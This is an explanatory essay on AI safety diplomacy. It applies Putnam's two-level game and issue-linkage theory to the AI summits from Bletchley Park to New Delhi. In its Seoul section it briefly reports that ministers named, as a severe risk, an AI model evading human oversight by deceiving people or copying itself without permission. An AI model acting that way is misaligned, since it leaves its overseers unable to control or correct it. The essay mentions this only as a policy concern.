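# How domestic priorities shape state positions in international AI safety negotiations

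## How domestic politics and issue linkage affect international bargaining

In international negotiations on AI safety, governments try to agree on how to test, control or restrict AI systems that could cause serious harm. During the 2020s they have held such talks at a series of AI summits, at the United Nations, in the Council of Europe and between the United States and China. They aim for a joint commitment, which may be a political declaration that no court will enforce or a legally binding treaty.

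Domestic and regional priorities can affect what a government will sign in AI safety negotiations, and a government can also use the talks to pursue those priorities. Some governments have chip makers that want to sell abroad. Others face elections, fear that automation will eliminate jobs, or are at war with a neighbour. Many have no advanced AI industry and want access to the technology.

Political scientists developed the main tools for studying how domestic politics and issue linkage affect international bargaining long before AI became a diplomatic subject, mostly from cases in trade, energy and arms control. In the two-level game model, a government bargains both with other states and with those at home whose consent it needs. Issue linkage means joining two or more subjects in a negotiation so that agreement on one depends on what happens on another.

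### The two-level game

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam modeled a national leader as negotiating at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at the international table, and party leaders, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the domestic one. A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other. If they dislike the result, a foreign partner can walk out and supporters at home can remove the leader from office.

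Putnam splits the process into two levels for analysis. At Level I, negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, the people each negotiator answers to decide, separately in each country, whether to ratify it. In practice the two levels overlap, because negotiators consult at home before they travel and may drop a deal before any vote if they expect it to be rejected there.

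Ratification here means any decision at home that an agreement needs before it can take effect, whether or not a constitution mentions it. The US Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties is one example. Ratification can also fail when trade unions in a debtor country refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. The idea applies outside democracies too. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. A domestic veto player is a person or body that can stop a state from joining or carrying out an agreement.

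At Level II, the domestic stage, constituents choose between the negotiated agreement and no agreement. They cannot amend the text alone, because any change must be renegotiated with the other country at Level I. A country's win-set is all the international agreements that would win the necessary domestic consent in this yes-or-no choice. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Putnam cites the long Anglo-Argentine talks over the Falkland Islands, in which one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons before the two countries went to war.

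A small win-set can nevertheless help a state in bargaining. Suppose two states, X and Y, bargain over a number between 0 and 100. X wants 0, and its legislature will accept anything up to 60. Y wants 100, and its legislature will accept anything from 30 upwards. Any number from 30 to 60 can pass in both countries. If Y adopts a stricter ratification rule that raises its minimum to 50, only numbers from 50 to 60 can pass in both, which suits Y. Its negotiator can truthfully tell X that nothing below 50 would pass at home. But if Y tightens the rule again and its minimum rises to 70, no number will satisfy both legislatures and the talks will fail.

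American officials used the need for Senate approval as leverage in the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, when the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the new treaty would need the votes of at least 67 senators. Every negotiator therefore has a reason to exaggerate domestic constraints. Putnam quotes an experienced British diplomat who called complaining about them "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". The other side often cannot check such claims, because governments tend to misread each other's internal politics. A delegate's claim that parliament would never accept a clause is thus weak evidence that parliament would reject it.

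Small win-sets also make promises less credible. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot deliver because it fails to win approval at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, US negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress never ratified the change. A partner who fears this will ask for more in return or decline to sign.

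The size of a win-set depends partly on how much people at home would lose without an agreement. When they would lose little, they will reject more of what their negotiators bring back, so Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to sign fewer agreements and bargain harder. A two-thirds voting requirement also shrinks the win-set, because it excludes deals that a simple majority would pass. A divided country may be easier to deal with than a united one. Suppose that 45 per cent of constituents like agreement P and would rather have nothing than agreement Q, while another 45 per cent like Q and would rather have nothing than P. The remaining 10 per cent prefer Q but would take either. Both agreements then have 55 per cent support against no agreement, and the negotiator can bring home whichever one the other country will accept. If instead 90 per cent like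 P and would rather have nothing than Q, only P can pass.

Leaders can refuse a deal that their own country would ratify. In Putnam's reading of 1919, perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France would have accepted, but President Woodrow Wilson rejected them.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam built his model around a meeting of the leaders of the main industrial democracies in Bonn. Western economies were still weak after the first oil shock, and President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the others recover. The Germans and Japanese protested that careful economic managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. They also complained about America's appetite for imported oil, which Carter could not curb because his energy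 programme had stalled in Congress.

The leaders settled all this in one package. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, agreed to additional fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national product. Carter promised to lift the controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Takeo Fukuda, the Japanese prime minister, pledged new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. The governments kept nearly all of these promises, although Carter's advisers postponed the final step until after the presidential election, and US oil prices were due to reach world levels only by October 1981.

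Putnam argues that this was possible because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. In Bonn, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry, along with Social Democrats and trade unionists, had argued privately for more stimulus but could not overcome the Finance Ministry, their liberal coalition partner and the central bank. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant to the end while letting others push him into a policy he privately favoured. In Tokyo, the trade ministry and its allies in business and the governing party used American pressure against a stubborn Ministry of Finance. In Washington, the senior economic officials wanted higher oil prices but the president's closest political aides did not, and American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder.

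An international deal can create an option that domestic bargaining could not have produced, and so change which coalition wins at home even if nobody's preferences change. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, and the oil promise is the clearest example. Suppose most American constituents oppose higher oil prices, but some would change their vote in return for more export jobs. Politicians in Washington cannot arrange that trade among themselves, because the jobs depend on faster growth abroad. A president can arrange it by securing a promise of growth from Germany and Japan.

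Putnam concludes that foreign pressure was necessary for these policies but would have failed without support inside each country. He admits that the counterfactual is hard to establish, and his informants weighed the causes differently. A Japanese finance official attributed 70 per cent of the outcome to foreign pressure and 30 per cent to internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed that the shares were equal. Bonn is also a favourable case, because the participants were allies and Putnam presents it as the clearest example of a summit that left every participant happier. He expects foreign pressure to provoke a backlash more often when the public sees its source as an adversary, so Bonn is a limited guide to the talks between the United States and China.

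### Framing, linkage and side payments

Much of what delegates say about their domestic concerns does not affect whether they will sign. A minister who tells a summit that AI-generated disinformation threatens her country's next election is framing AI risk in terms of a domestic concern, without making agreement depend on that concern. She would be using linkage if she said her country would sign only if others lifted their export controls on chips. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defined linkage as a state making its actions on one issue depend on how another state behaves on a different one.

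Linked issues differ in how closely they are related. Tactical linkage joins issues with no inherent connection for leverage, as when a state refuses to sign an AI text until its partner cuts a steel tariff. Substantive linkage joins issues that the parties believe are connected, such as safety testing and access to AI models, since an institute cannot test a model it cannot access. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, credits the distinction to Kenneth Oye. Haas himself emphasized knowledge. As governments learn how problems interact, they redefine their objectives and group issues they used to treat separately, so a connection that once looked contrived may later seem obvious.

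People often disagree about whether a linkage is tactical or reflects a real connection between the issues. Haas drew heavily on Robert Rothstein's study of a programme that linked trade in several commodities, although Rothstein regarded the linkage as essentially tactical, a way to hold together a varied coalition of developing countries. Parties to a negotiation may likewise disagree, with one believing in the connection and another seeing only a threat. A developing country that asks for computing power before it accepts safety rules may sincerely believe that it cannot follow the rules without it. The country that would supply the computing power may think the other is simply demanding something in return for its agreement.

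Economists and political scientists have disagreed more about whom issue linkage serves than about whether it works. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-publicised linkage proposals of their day seemed to come from countries that dominated one area and wanted to extend that dominance to another. They used the economics of exchange to explore another motive, which is that states can reach more mutually beneficial agreements when they trade across subjects. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argued that adding a subject can open a zone of possible agreement, meaning a range of deals that all parties prefer to none, but can also give the stronger party a one-sided gain, or shrink or destroy the zone.

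A side payment is a benefit on another issue, given to win the consent of a foreign government or a domestic group. The Carter White House offered public works projects, among other inducements, to help persuade wavering senators to ratify the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam argues that a negotiator should judge a side payment much more by how much it raises the chance of ratification than by its total value to the country. A modest concession to an undecided group can help more than a large one to people who already support the deal. Side payments often involve linkage, since the giver usually makes them conditional on a signature. Synergistic linkage is a narrower term for cases where the international deal itself provides a benefit that domestic politics could not. It excludes a bridge or road that Congress could have funded anyway.

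### When a package succeeds and when it fails

In a hypothetical example, states A and B are considering two deals, one on AI safety and one on access to advanced chips. The numbers measure how much better or worse off each state would be than with no agreement, and each state accepts anything above zero.

| Proposal | State A | State B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety deal alone | +4 | −1 | B refuses |
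| Chip-access deal alone | −2 | +5 | A refuses |
| Both deals together | +2 | +4 | Both accept |
| Both deals, with a veto player in A (+1 on safety, −3 on access) | +2, but −2 for the veto player | +4 | The veto player blocks A |
| Both deals, with a regional demand from a third state that costs A 3 | −1 | +4 | A refuses |

Neither deal can pass alone, because each would leave one side worse off. Together they give A a net gain of 2 (4 − 2) and B a net gain of 4 (5 − 1). The package works because A cares more about safety and B cares more about chips, so each concedes on the issue where it loses less. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls this condition "offsetting distributional patterns". If both states had cared most about chips, linking the two issues might have achieved nothing.

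The package can fail if A has a veto player, such as a legislature that gains a little from safety (+1) and loses more from chip sales to B (−3). The legislature would lose 2 overall and block the package, even though A as a whole would gain 2. It would ratify the safety deal alone, but B will not sign that, so neither deal is acceptable to both. B gains 4 from the package, so it might be able to offer the legislature a side payment worth more than 2. But B would have to know who in A was blocking the deal and what that body wanted, and governments are often poor at finding this out.

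The third state causes a different failure. Suppose there is again no veto player, but a third country will join only if the text also meets a regional demand, such as a clause about its conflict with a neighbour, and that this clause reduces A's result by 3. A's result falls from +2 to −1, so A refuses. If A and B can sign without the third state, they will leave it out and keep their gains. Under a consensus rule, which lets any participating state block a text by objecting, the third state can hold up the agreement until somebody drops the demand or compensates A. B gains enough to compensate A for this as well, but each further claimant reduces B's remaining gain.

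The same calculation applies to formal rules that require every agreement to cover several subjects. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, modelled such a requirement for countries that trade with each other and share pollution. They found that it makes multilateral cooperation more viable in some cases and has no effect in others. The example also leaves out the effort of bargaining, which increases with each subject. Sebenius warned that unforeseen interactions and the need for more information can invalidate a calculation that looked sound. Statistical tests of linkage address how often real packages succeed.

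### Nixon, Okinawa and Japanese textiles

Whoever decides which subjects go into a package gains power. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) models a president who bargains with both Congress and a foreign government. Only the president can make a proposal, and either of the other two can veto it and keep the status quo. In a simplified version, each policy runs from 0, the foreign government's ideal, to 1, the ideal of Congress, and the president wants 0.5. One policy is currently at 0.75, and Congress vetoes any move down to 0.5. The other is at 0.25, and the foreign government vetoes any move up, so neither policy changes.

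The president then proposes 0.5 on both policies at once. Congress loses on one policy and gains on the other, and the reverse is true for the foreign government. Suppose each player judges an outcome by its straight-line distance from that player's ideal point. The package is about 0.71 from Congress's ideal point, while the existing policies are about 0.79 from it. The distances are the same for the foreign government, so both prefer the package, and the president gets exactly what he wanted without making a side payment.

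Musgrave tested the idea on the Nixon administration. The United States had held Okinawa since the Second World War. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had promised Japan that the island would be returned free of nuclear weapons, but the United States wanted the right to keep using it for them. In a separate dispute, Nixon, who owed a political debt to Southern textile interests for their help in 1968, wanted Japan to limit its textile exports. But Japanese textile firms were an important part of Sato's coalition.

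Around May 1969, Nixon decided to link the return of Okinawa to Japanese textile exports, although his economic advisers and the State Department were inclined against it. At a summit that November, Sato secretly accepted the American terms on nuclear weapons and also agreed to restrain textile exports. Opposition in Japan then kept him from delivering the textile agreement for almost two years. Putnam lists this broken promise among his examples of a leader unable to secure ratification. The White House continued to link the two issues, reminding Sato that Southern senators could block the treaty returning Okinawa. In September 1971, Nixon gave the Japanese foreign minister a deadline of 15 October for the textile agreement. Japan signed it that day, and the Senate approved the Okinawa treaty on 10 November.

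President Nixon did not think textiles mattered to the nation. In April 1971, he asked his aides whether textiles were worth the trouble and answered, "Not at all." But he needed a win on textiles to satisfy a domestic constituency and to head off a broader protectionist law in Congress.

Nixon could have linked trade to security with Taiwan as well. Taiwan's textile exports to the United States were growing fast, American mills wanted limits on those too, and Taiwan depended on American protection even more visibly than Japan did. Treasury Secretary John Connally proposed threatening to withdraw American forces. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, rejected the idea at once because they were negotiating secretly with Beijing and feared that any wavering over Taiwan would disturb those talks. Connally did not know about the talks. The United States could not use linkage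 with Canada, whose car exports were causing similar complaints, because the two countries' defence was so intertwined that no security threat would have been plausible.

The three cases suggest that an executive that controls the agenda can force a linkage or refuse one, and Musgrave concludes that the power to refuse may matter more. The evidence is unusually intimate because it comes from White House tapes and transcripts of phone calls that nobody intended for publication. But it is also narrow, since three of the four cases in the paper come from one administration and concern relations between the United States and much weaker allies. The model assumes that all players know each other's preferences, which fits poorly with Musgrave's own finding that Nixon, Kissinger and Sato all misjudged how much the Japanese political system would tolerate.

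### How to judge an agreement and trace its causes

To say what linkage does to an agreement one has to know what to look at, and a count of signatures is not enough. Five measures cover most of what matters in a joint commitment:

- participation: which states join, and whether they include those with the most capable AI industries;
- content: what the text obliges its members to do, and what its carve-outs (clauses that exclude an activity or an actor, such as national security or private companies) leave untouched;
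- legal force: whether the text binds in law or only states an intention;
- verification: whether anyone can check that members comply;
- implementation: what governments do afterwards.

A carve-out for military uses may persuade a reluctant state to join but weaken the agreement's content. Legal force does not guarantee results, and states sometimes keep pledges without it. The Bonn package consisted of political pledges, with no set order for carrying them out and no protection if a partner failed to act. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. He still acted, because breaking the pledge would have done serious political and diplomatic damage. In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) uses a formal model to explain why linkage might help. If breaking a promise at home also brings down cooperation abroad, a government has more reason to keep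 both promises. Under some conditions in the same model, however, governments do better to keep domestic and international promises separate.

It is harder to show that a domestic concern caused a state's position than to describe the agreement, but three kinds of evidence are stronger than speeches. The first is a country reversing its position after a new party takes office, when little else has changed. The second is a documented veto, such as a lost vote, a law that forbids the step, or a coalition partner's recorded refusal. The third is a government stating an explicit condition, then signing when others meet it and holding out when they do not.

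Shifts in position after elections, claims of a domestic veto, and conditions attached to a deal can all mislead. Elections sometimes coincide with wars or technical breakthroughs that would have moved any government. A negotiator may blame a veto for a refusal that was voluntary. A condition may be an opening bid that the government intends to drop. Even a well-documented condition can be interpreted in different ways. In the years before the First World War, Britain's ambassador warned the Japanese prime minister that anger over Japan's proposed tariffs would affect the renewal of the Anglo-Japanese alliance, and Japan softened its proposal. The political scientist Christina Davis took this as a case of domestic economic interests overriding security concerns, but Musgrave thinks the British cabinet may have saved the alliance by using Parliament's anger to extract a concession that made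 renewal possible.

Historians can settle some of these questions for the Nixon years by listening to the White House tapes. Researchers studying AI negotiations have no comparable record and rely mostly on public statements, votes, laws and press reports, so their conclusions about motive have to be modest.

### The rival explanation from relative power

A state's position may depend on its place among other states rather than on its domestic politics. On this view, what matters is the state's strength, its dependence on others, and how an agreement would affect its lead or lag. A country ahead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, will resist limits that let its competitors catch up. A country behind will ask for access to technology and for restraints on the leader. Governments may explain these positions in terms of jobs and elections, but any government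 in the same situation would take them. Putnam criticized a strong version of this view, which held that a state follows the demands of the international system "at all times and under all circumstances". He objected that in Bonn, Tokyo and Washington in 1978 the central decision-makers could not agree on what the national interest was.

That objection defeats only the strong version. Power can still determine which demands a state can make and whose domestic troubles other states will accommodate. The Nixon cases support this as much as they support Musgrave's emphasis on presidential politics. Leverage over Okinawa made the textile deal with Japan possible, and the lack of leverage over Canada ruled out a similar deal. In the Taiwanese case, the textile lobby pressed Nixon as it had over Japan, but he overrode it for the sake of a larger realignment among great powers.

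Domestic politics and relative power lead to different predictions in a few situations. Power alone cannot explain why a new government reverses a country's position while the country's relative strength stays the same. A domestic explanation is harder to defend when successive governments with opposed programmes and different supporters hold the same position. Chip export restrictions are difficult to attribute to either cause because they affect both the revenue of domestic firms and the balance of capability abroad. A government defending or relaxing them may have both motives and state only the more respectable one.

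## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with about 150 delegates. South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025. India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, and some 35,000 people came, according to Investor.bg's *Как глобалните усилия за безопасност на изкуствения интелект се обърнаха*, a Bulgarian version of a Politico report. Each summit produced at least one joint declaration. None of the declarations is legally binding or gives anyone the power to check whether governments keep their word, so they differ mainly in who joined and what the participants promised to do.

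### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government wanted Britain to lead on AI safety without imposing much new law on AI companies. Ministers told the UK Parliament that before the summit they had consulted hundreds of people and organisations in Britain and encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. They had also launched what they called the world's first AI Safety Institute so the state could test models itself.

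In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. They were concerned about deliberate misuse and about loss of control, in which a system does not act as its makers intend, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to identify shared risks and study them together, and to develop their own safety policies, including tools for testing models. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "national circumstances" let each government decide what this meant domestically.

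The signatories also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Sunak's government had described its own policy as "pro-innovation" since March of that year, so the text reflected at least one British domestic preference. Development was also part of the summits from the start. The signatories welcomed policies to help poorer countries build AI capacity, but no clause made the safety undertakings depend on that help.

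In Seoul, the hosts gave innovation and inclusion the same standing as safety. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak had promoted all three in a joint article before the summit, the Korea Economic Institute reported, and South Korea pledged to create its own safety institute. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, the leaders of ten countries and the EU described the three as "inter-related goals". Substantive linkage starts from the belief that goals are related, but the leaders did not require progress on one goal as a condition for progress on another.

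The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU accepted a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database. It has the most exact safety language of the whole series and describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported this as a commitment to shared limits, but the ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

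The same ministers wrote at similar length about the economy and public services. They wanted to use AI in welfare, education, healthcare, manufacturing and finance, to retrain workers, and to do joint research with developing countries. They also encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips, a clause that the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily put in its headline, *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*. South Korea, the host, is one of the world's main chip producers, so the clause probably suited its industry. Other governments gave up nothing by accepting it, and there is no sign that anyone dropped a safety clause in return. China, Brazil and Ireland, which had accepted the Bletchley declaration, did not join this statement, while Mexico joined for the first time.

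### Paris and the investment agenda

France and India co-chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to draw capital to France and to show that Europe could build its own AI. On the eve of the summit he announced about €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, most of it private.

The joint text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated by the Council of the European Union. The signatories called for a rights-based approach to AI, action against inequality, and help for developing countries, Business Standard (2025) reported. They also wanted a more diverse "AI ecosystem", which would suit French companies such as Mistral AI, which compete with much larger American ones. The investment deals, which were separate from the text, helped Macron at home and gave other governments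 no obvious reason to sign.

On safety, the signatories of the Paris declaration praised the work done at Bletchley Park and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to reliable information. They set no risk thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by then. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the reference to information but complained that the signatories had committed to no concrete measures. The group counted 62 signatories, 32 more than at Bletchley. Business Standard had earlier reported 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

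All EU member states endorsed the statement before the summit opened. They did so by written procedure on the evening of 6 February, after officials had extended the procedure twice, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The speeches in Paris may help explain why two governments refused the statement, but they are unlikely to have shaped its wording.

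### Why the United States and Britain refused

Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and made four main points:

- American AI should remain the world's standard.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI should be free of ideological bias, and governments should not use it for censorship.
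- AI should create jobs for American workers rather than replace them.

Vance also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, an obvious reference to China. He gave both domestic and international reasons in the speech, but did not say which clauses of the summit statement the United States rejected.

The timing points to domestic politics. Under President Joe Biden, the United States had accepted the Bletchley declaration and both Seoul texts. It refused the Paris statement three weeks after Donald Trump took office. Mohan (2026) notes in *Modi and Trump, in different ways, reshape global discourse on AI* that Trump had overturned Biden's efforts to regulate AI within a week of his inauguration. Congress played no part in these decisions, because a non-binding declaration needs no ratification. No domestic veto player forced the reversal, which came from the different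 preferences of the new president and his advisers.

Rivalry with China explains the timing less well. Biden's government also saw China as its main technological rival and restricted chip sales to it, yet it accepted the Bletchley declaration alongside China. The rivalry did intensify in the same weeks as the government changed, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. A Democratic president might also have become warier of new commitments. But the Paris statement did not limit what American companies could build, so signing it would hardly have slowed them down.

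A change of party does not fully explain the American reversal either. Trump's first administration worked with allies on the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and Trump issued an order on responsible AI in 2020. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who are critics of the current policy, make this point in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on ‘Domination’*. They run a research centre that compares national AI strategies, and they had not seen a sharper reversal in five years. Between 2020 and 2025, Trump's coalition expanded to include prominent technology investors who opposed regulation. AI also became far more valuable, commercially and militarily, which would have raised the stakes for any president.

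The change of government is still the better explanation for the refusal in Paris. Competition with China better explains why the new administration instead wanted other countries to buy American technology.

Britain's refusal is harder to explain. Britain too had changed governing parties since Seoul, with Labour replacing Sunak's government in July 2024. A government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the Paris statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Investor.bg also reported that Britain refused partly because the text had moved so far from the summits' original safety aims. Days later, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the official explanation.

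Britain's later conduct fits that explanation less well. The same Labour government accepted the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about dangerous AI. If thin safety content had been the decisive objection in Paris, it should have applied again a year later. Britain has also made the same choice as the United States at all four summits. That could reflect a wish to stay on good terms with Washington, on which Britain depends for technology and defence, although Downing Street denied following the American lead in Paris. Direct competition with China explains little about Britain's choices, since Britain is not close to leading in frontier AI.

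### New Delhi and the American offer

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, used the Paris summit to secure the next one for New Delhi. In Mohan's account, Modi wanted to put India at the centre of the global debate on AI and win foreign support for its technological growth. India had a large pool of talent, companies with money to invest, and an increasingly close partnership with the United States. The Ambani, Adani and Tata conglomerates announced major AI investments at the New Delhi summit. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) put the total pledged at more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology ventures.

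India's development agenda shaped the declaration much more than France's investment plans had shaped the Paris statement. Most of the seven themes in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) concern growth, skills, access to computing resources, and the use of AI in science or public services. Yet India obtained no firm promises even on these. The signatories "take note of" a voluntary charter on sharing access to AI, a voluntary collection of successful uses, and voluntary principles on retraining workers, but no government promised another chips, money or models.

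The section on secure and trusted AI is two paragraphs long. In it, the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

Eighty-eight countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February, a day later than expected, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. The ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency for rural development. The United States signed alongside China, Iran and Russia, as MeriTalk noted, so China's presence is unlikely to be why it refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The president and the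 rivalry with China had not changed. The most obvious difference is the New Delhi text, which was closer to the administration's preference for voluntary, industry-led measures.

India may have chosen that wording to win the American signature, but the public record does not show it. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is almost word for word the final version and already contains the phrase about industry-led measures. It is marked "revised", so at least one earlier draft existed, and any bargaining over the phrase probably took place before the summit. India also had its own reasons to prefer voluntary rules. Mohan argues that Modi and Trump both wanted countries to use AI rather than restrain it.

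Mohan also sees the emphasis on voluntary commitments as a sign that great-power rivalry had made global rules nearly impossible. However, the earlier declarations were voluntary too, including the detailed one from Seoul. Rivalry may have kept governments from negotiating a treaty, but it does not explain why the 2026 declaration contained so much less about safety than the 2024 one.

Washington sent no senior political delegation to New Delhi, but its officials and companies had two offers to make. The first was the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had created by executive order in July 2025. It lets groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models and applications, with help from federal agencies on financing. The second was Pax Silica, a State Department initiative from December 2025 that brings partner countries together to secure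 the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. India joined it during the week of the summit.

Both offers could serve as side payments, but no published document ties either offer to signing the summit declaration. India had little need of an inducement to sign, since it had drafted the text itself, and most of the other signatories had not joined Pax Silica. The offers are more likely to influence Indian policy over time, because a country that builds its services on American chips and models has more to lose from a dispute with Washington. Hickok and Rotenberg object that the exports policy creates technological dependence instead of shared rules. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities*, made a similar argument from India's perspective in September 2026. Users abroad had briefly lost access to the top American models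 in June, and the article cited this as a reason to build more at home.

### Whether the wider agenda weakened safety

Critics argue that hosts diluted the safety agenda by adding other subjects, and the summit declarations support this. An opinion article in Mint, *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, noted that the organisers had dropped "safety" from the summit's name after Bletchley and later replaced it with "action" and then "impact". It called the New Delhi text empty language that dozens of countries could sign without changing anything. Amber Sinha of the digital rights group EDRi told Politico that safety had been pushed into the background, a change he had already seen in Paris.

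| Declaration | Countries | Dangers the signatories named | What they promised on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28, later 29 | Misuse, loss of control, disinformation | Shared research and national safety policies |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Work towards risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 at an early count | Threats to reliable information, among others | Continued work, without concrete measures |
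| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | No specific danger | Voluntary sharing of tools and good practice |

The summit statements plainly lost safety content, but the wider agenda alone may not explain the loss. Ministers in Seoul wrote about hospitals, chips and developing countries and still produced the most precise account of dangerous capabilities. Afterwards, France and India, as hosts, cared more about other subjects, and the United States no longer wanted governments to emphasise safety. The American refusal to sign cannot explain everything, because the Paris statement was thin on safety even without an American signature, though its drafters may have softened it in the hope of getting one.

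Defenders of the wider agenda reply that it attracted states that a summit on frontier risk would not have. Of the 90 countries on the New Delhi list, 63 never joined the Bletchley declaration. Twelve are African, compared with three at Bletchley. Many of these governments have no frontier AI companies to regulate and want access to the technology, a demand they also make at the United Nations.

The reply is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting, so most of the countries missing from its list did not choose to stay away. Several developing countries that did attend, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, accepted both the Bletchley declaration and the detailed safety language from Seoul. The Bletchley text included a paragraph on development and the Seoul text a section on inclusion, which may have helped persuade them. But none of the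 four governments is known to have demanded anything on the scale of the New Delhi agenda as a condition of signing.

Two later calls give a rough indication of how many governments will support a text about frontier risk alone. In 2026 Norway and Finland issued a call for the control of frontier models, and on 9 November Macron announced another at a remote meeting of governments and companies. Under Macron's call, developers agree to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the call also supports independent evaluations covering misuse and loss of control, with a public directory for non-sensitive results. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that 32 states and the European Commission supported the Nordic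 call, while 17 states and ten developers supported the French one.

Both figures are well below 90, which suggests that governments get less participation when they ask for more on safety. But the counts are recent, and the French call is still open to new supporters. Britain, which had refused Macron's statement in 2025, took part in his 2026 meeting. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and promised to make AI prominent in Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

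Some safety work also continued outside the main declarations. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU backed coordinated safety research in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which was attached to their declaration and published by the UK government. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, told Politico in New Delhi that discussion of trust and safety had become marginal at the summit, but also that the wider conversation had split into separate parts. If he is right, there is more cooperation on safety than the declarations show. But this specialist work still depends on political support, and a summit is one of the few occasions when heads of government can give it.

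In the four declarations, the hosts mostly put safety and access side by side and kept the commitments on each weak enough for almost everyone to accept. This allowed more countries to join, but none of the declarations shows governments exchanging commitments on one for commitments on the other. Richer states did not promise computing power in return for stricter testing, and poorer states did not make their signatures conditional on receiving it. The declarations therefore created none of the mutual dependence that can give states a reason to keep their promises.

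### Plans for the Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to keep its use safe and responsible, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

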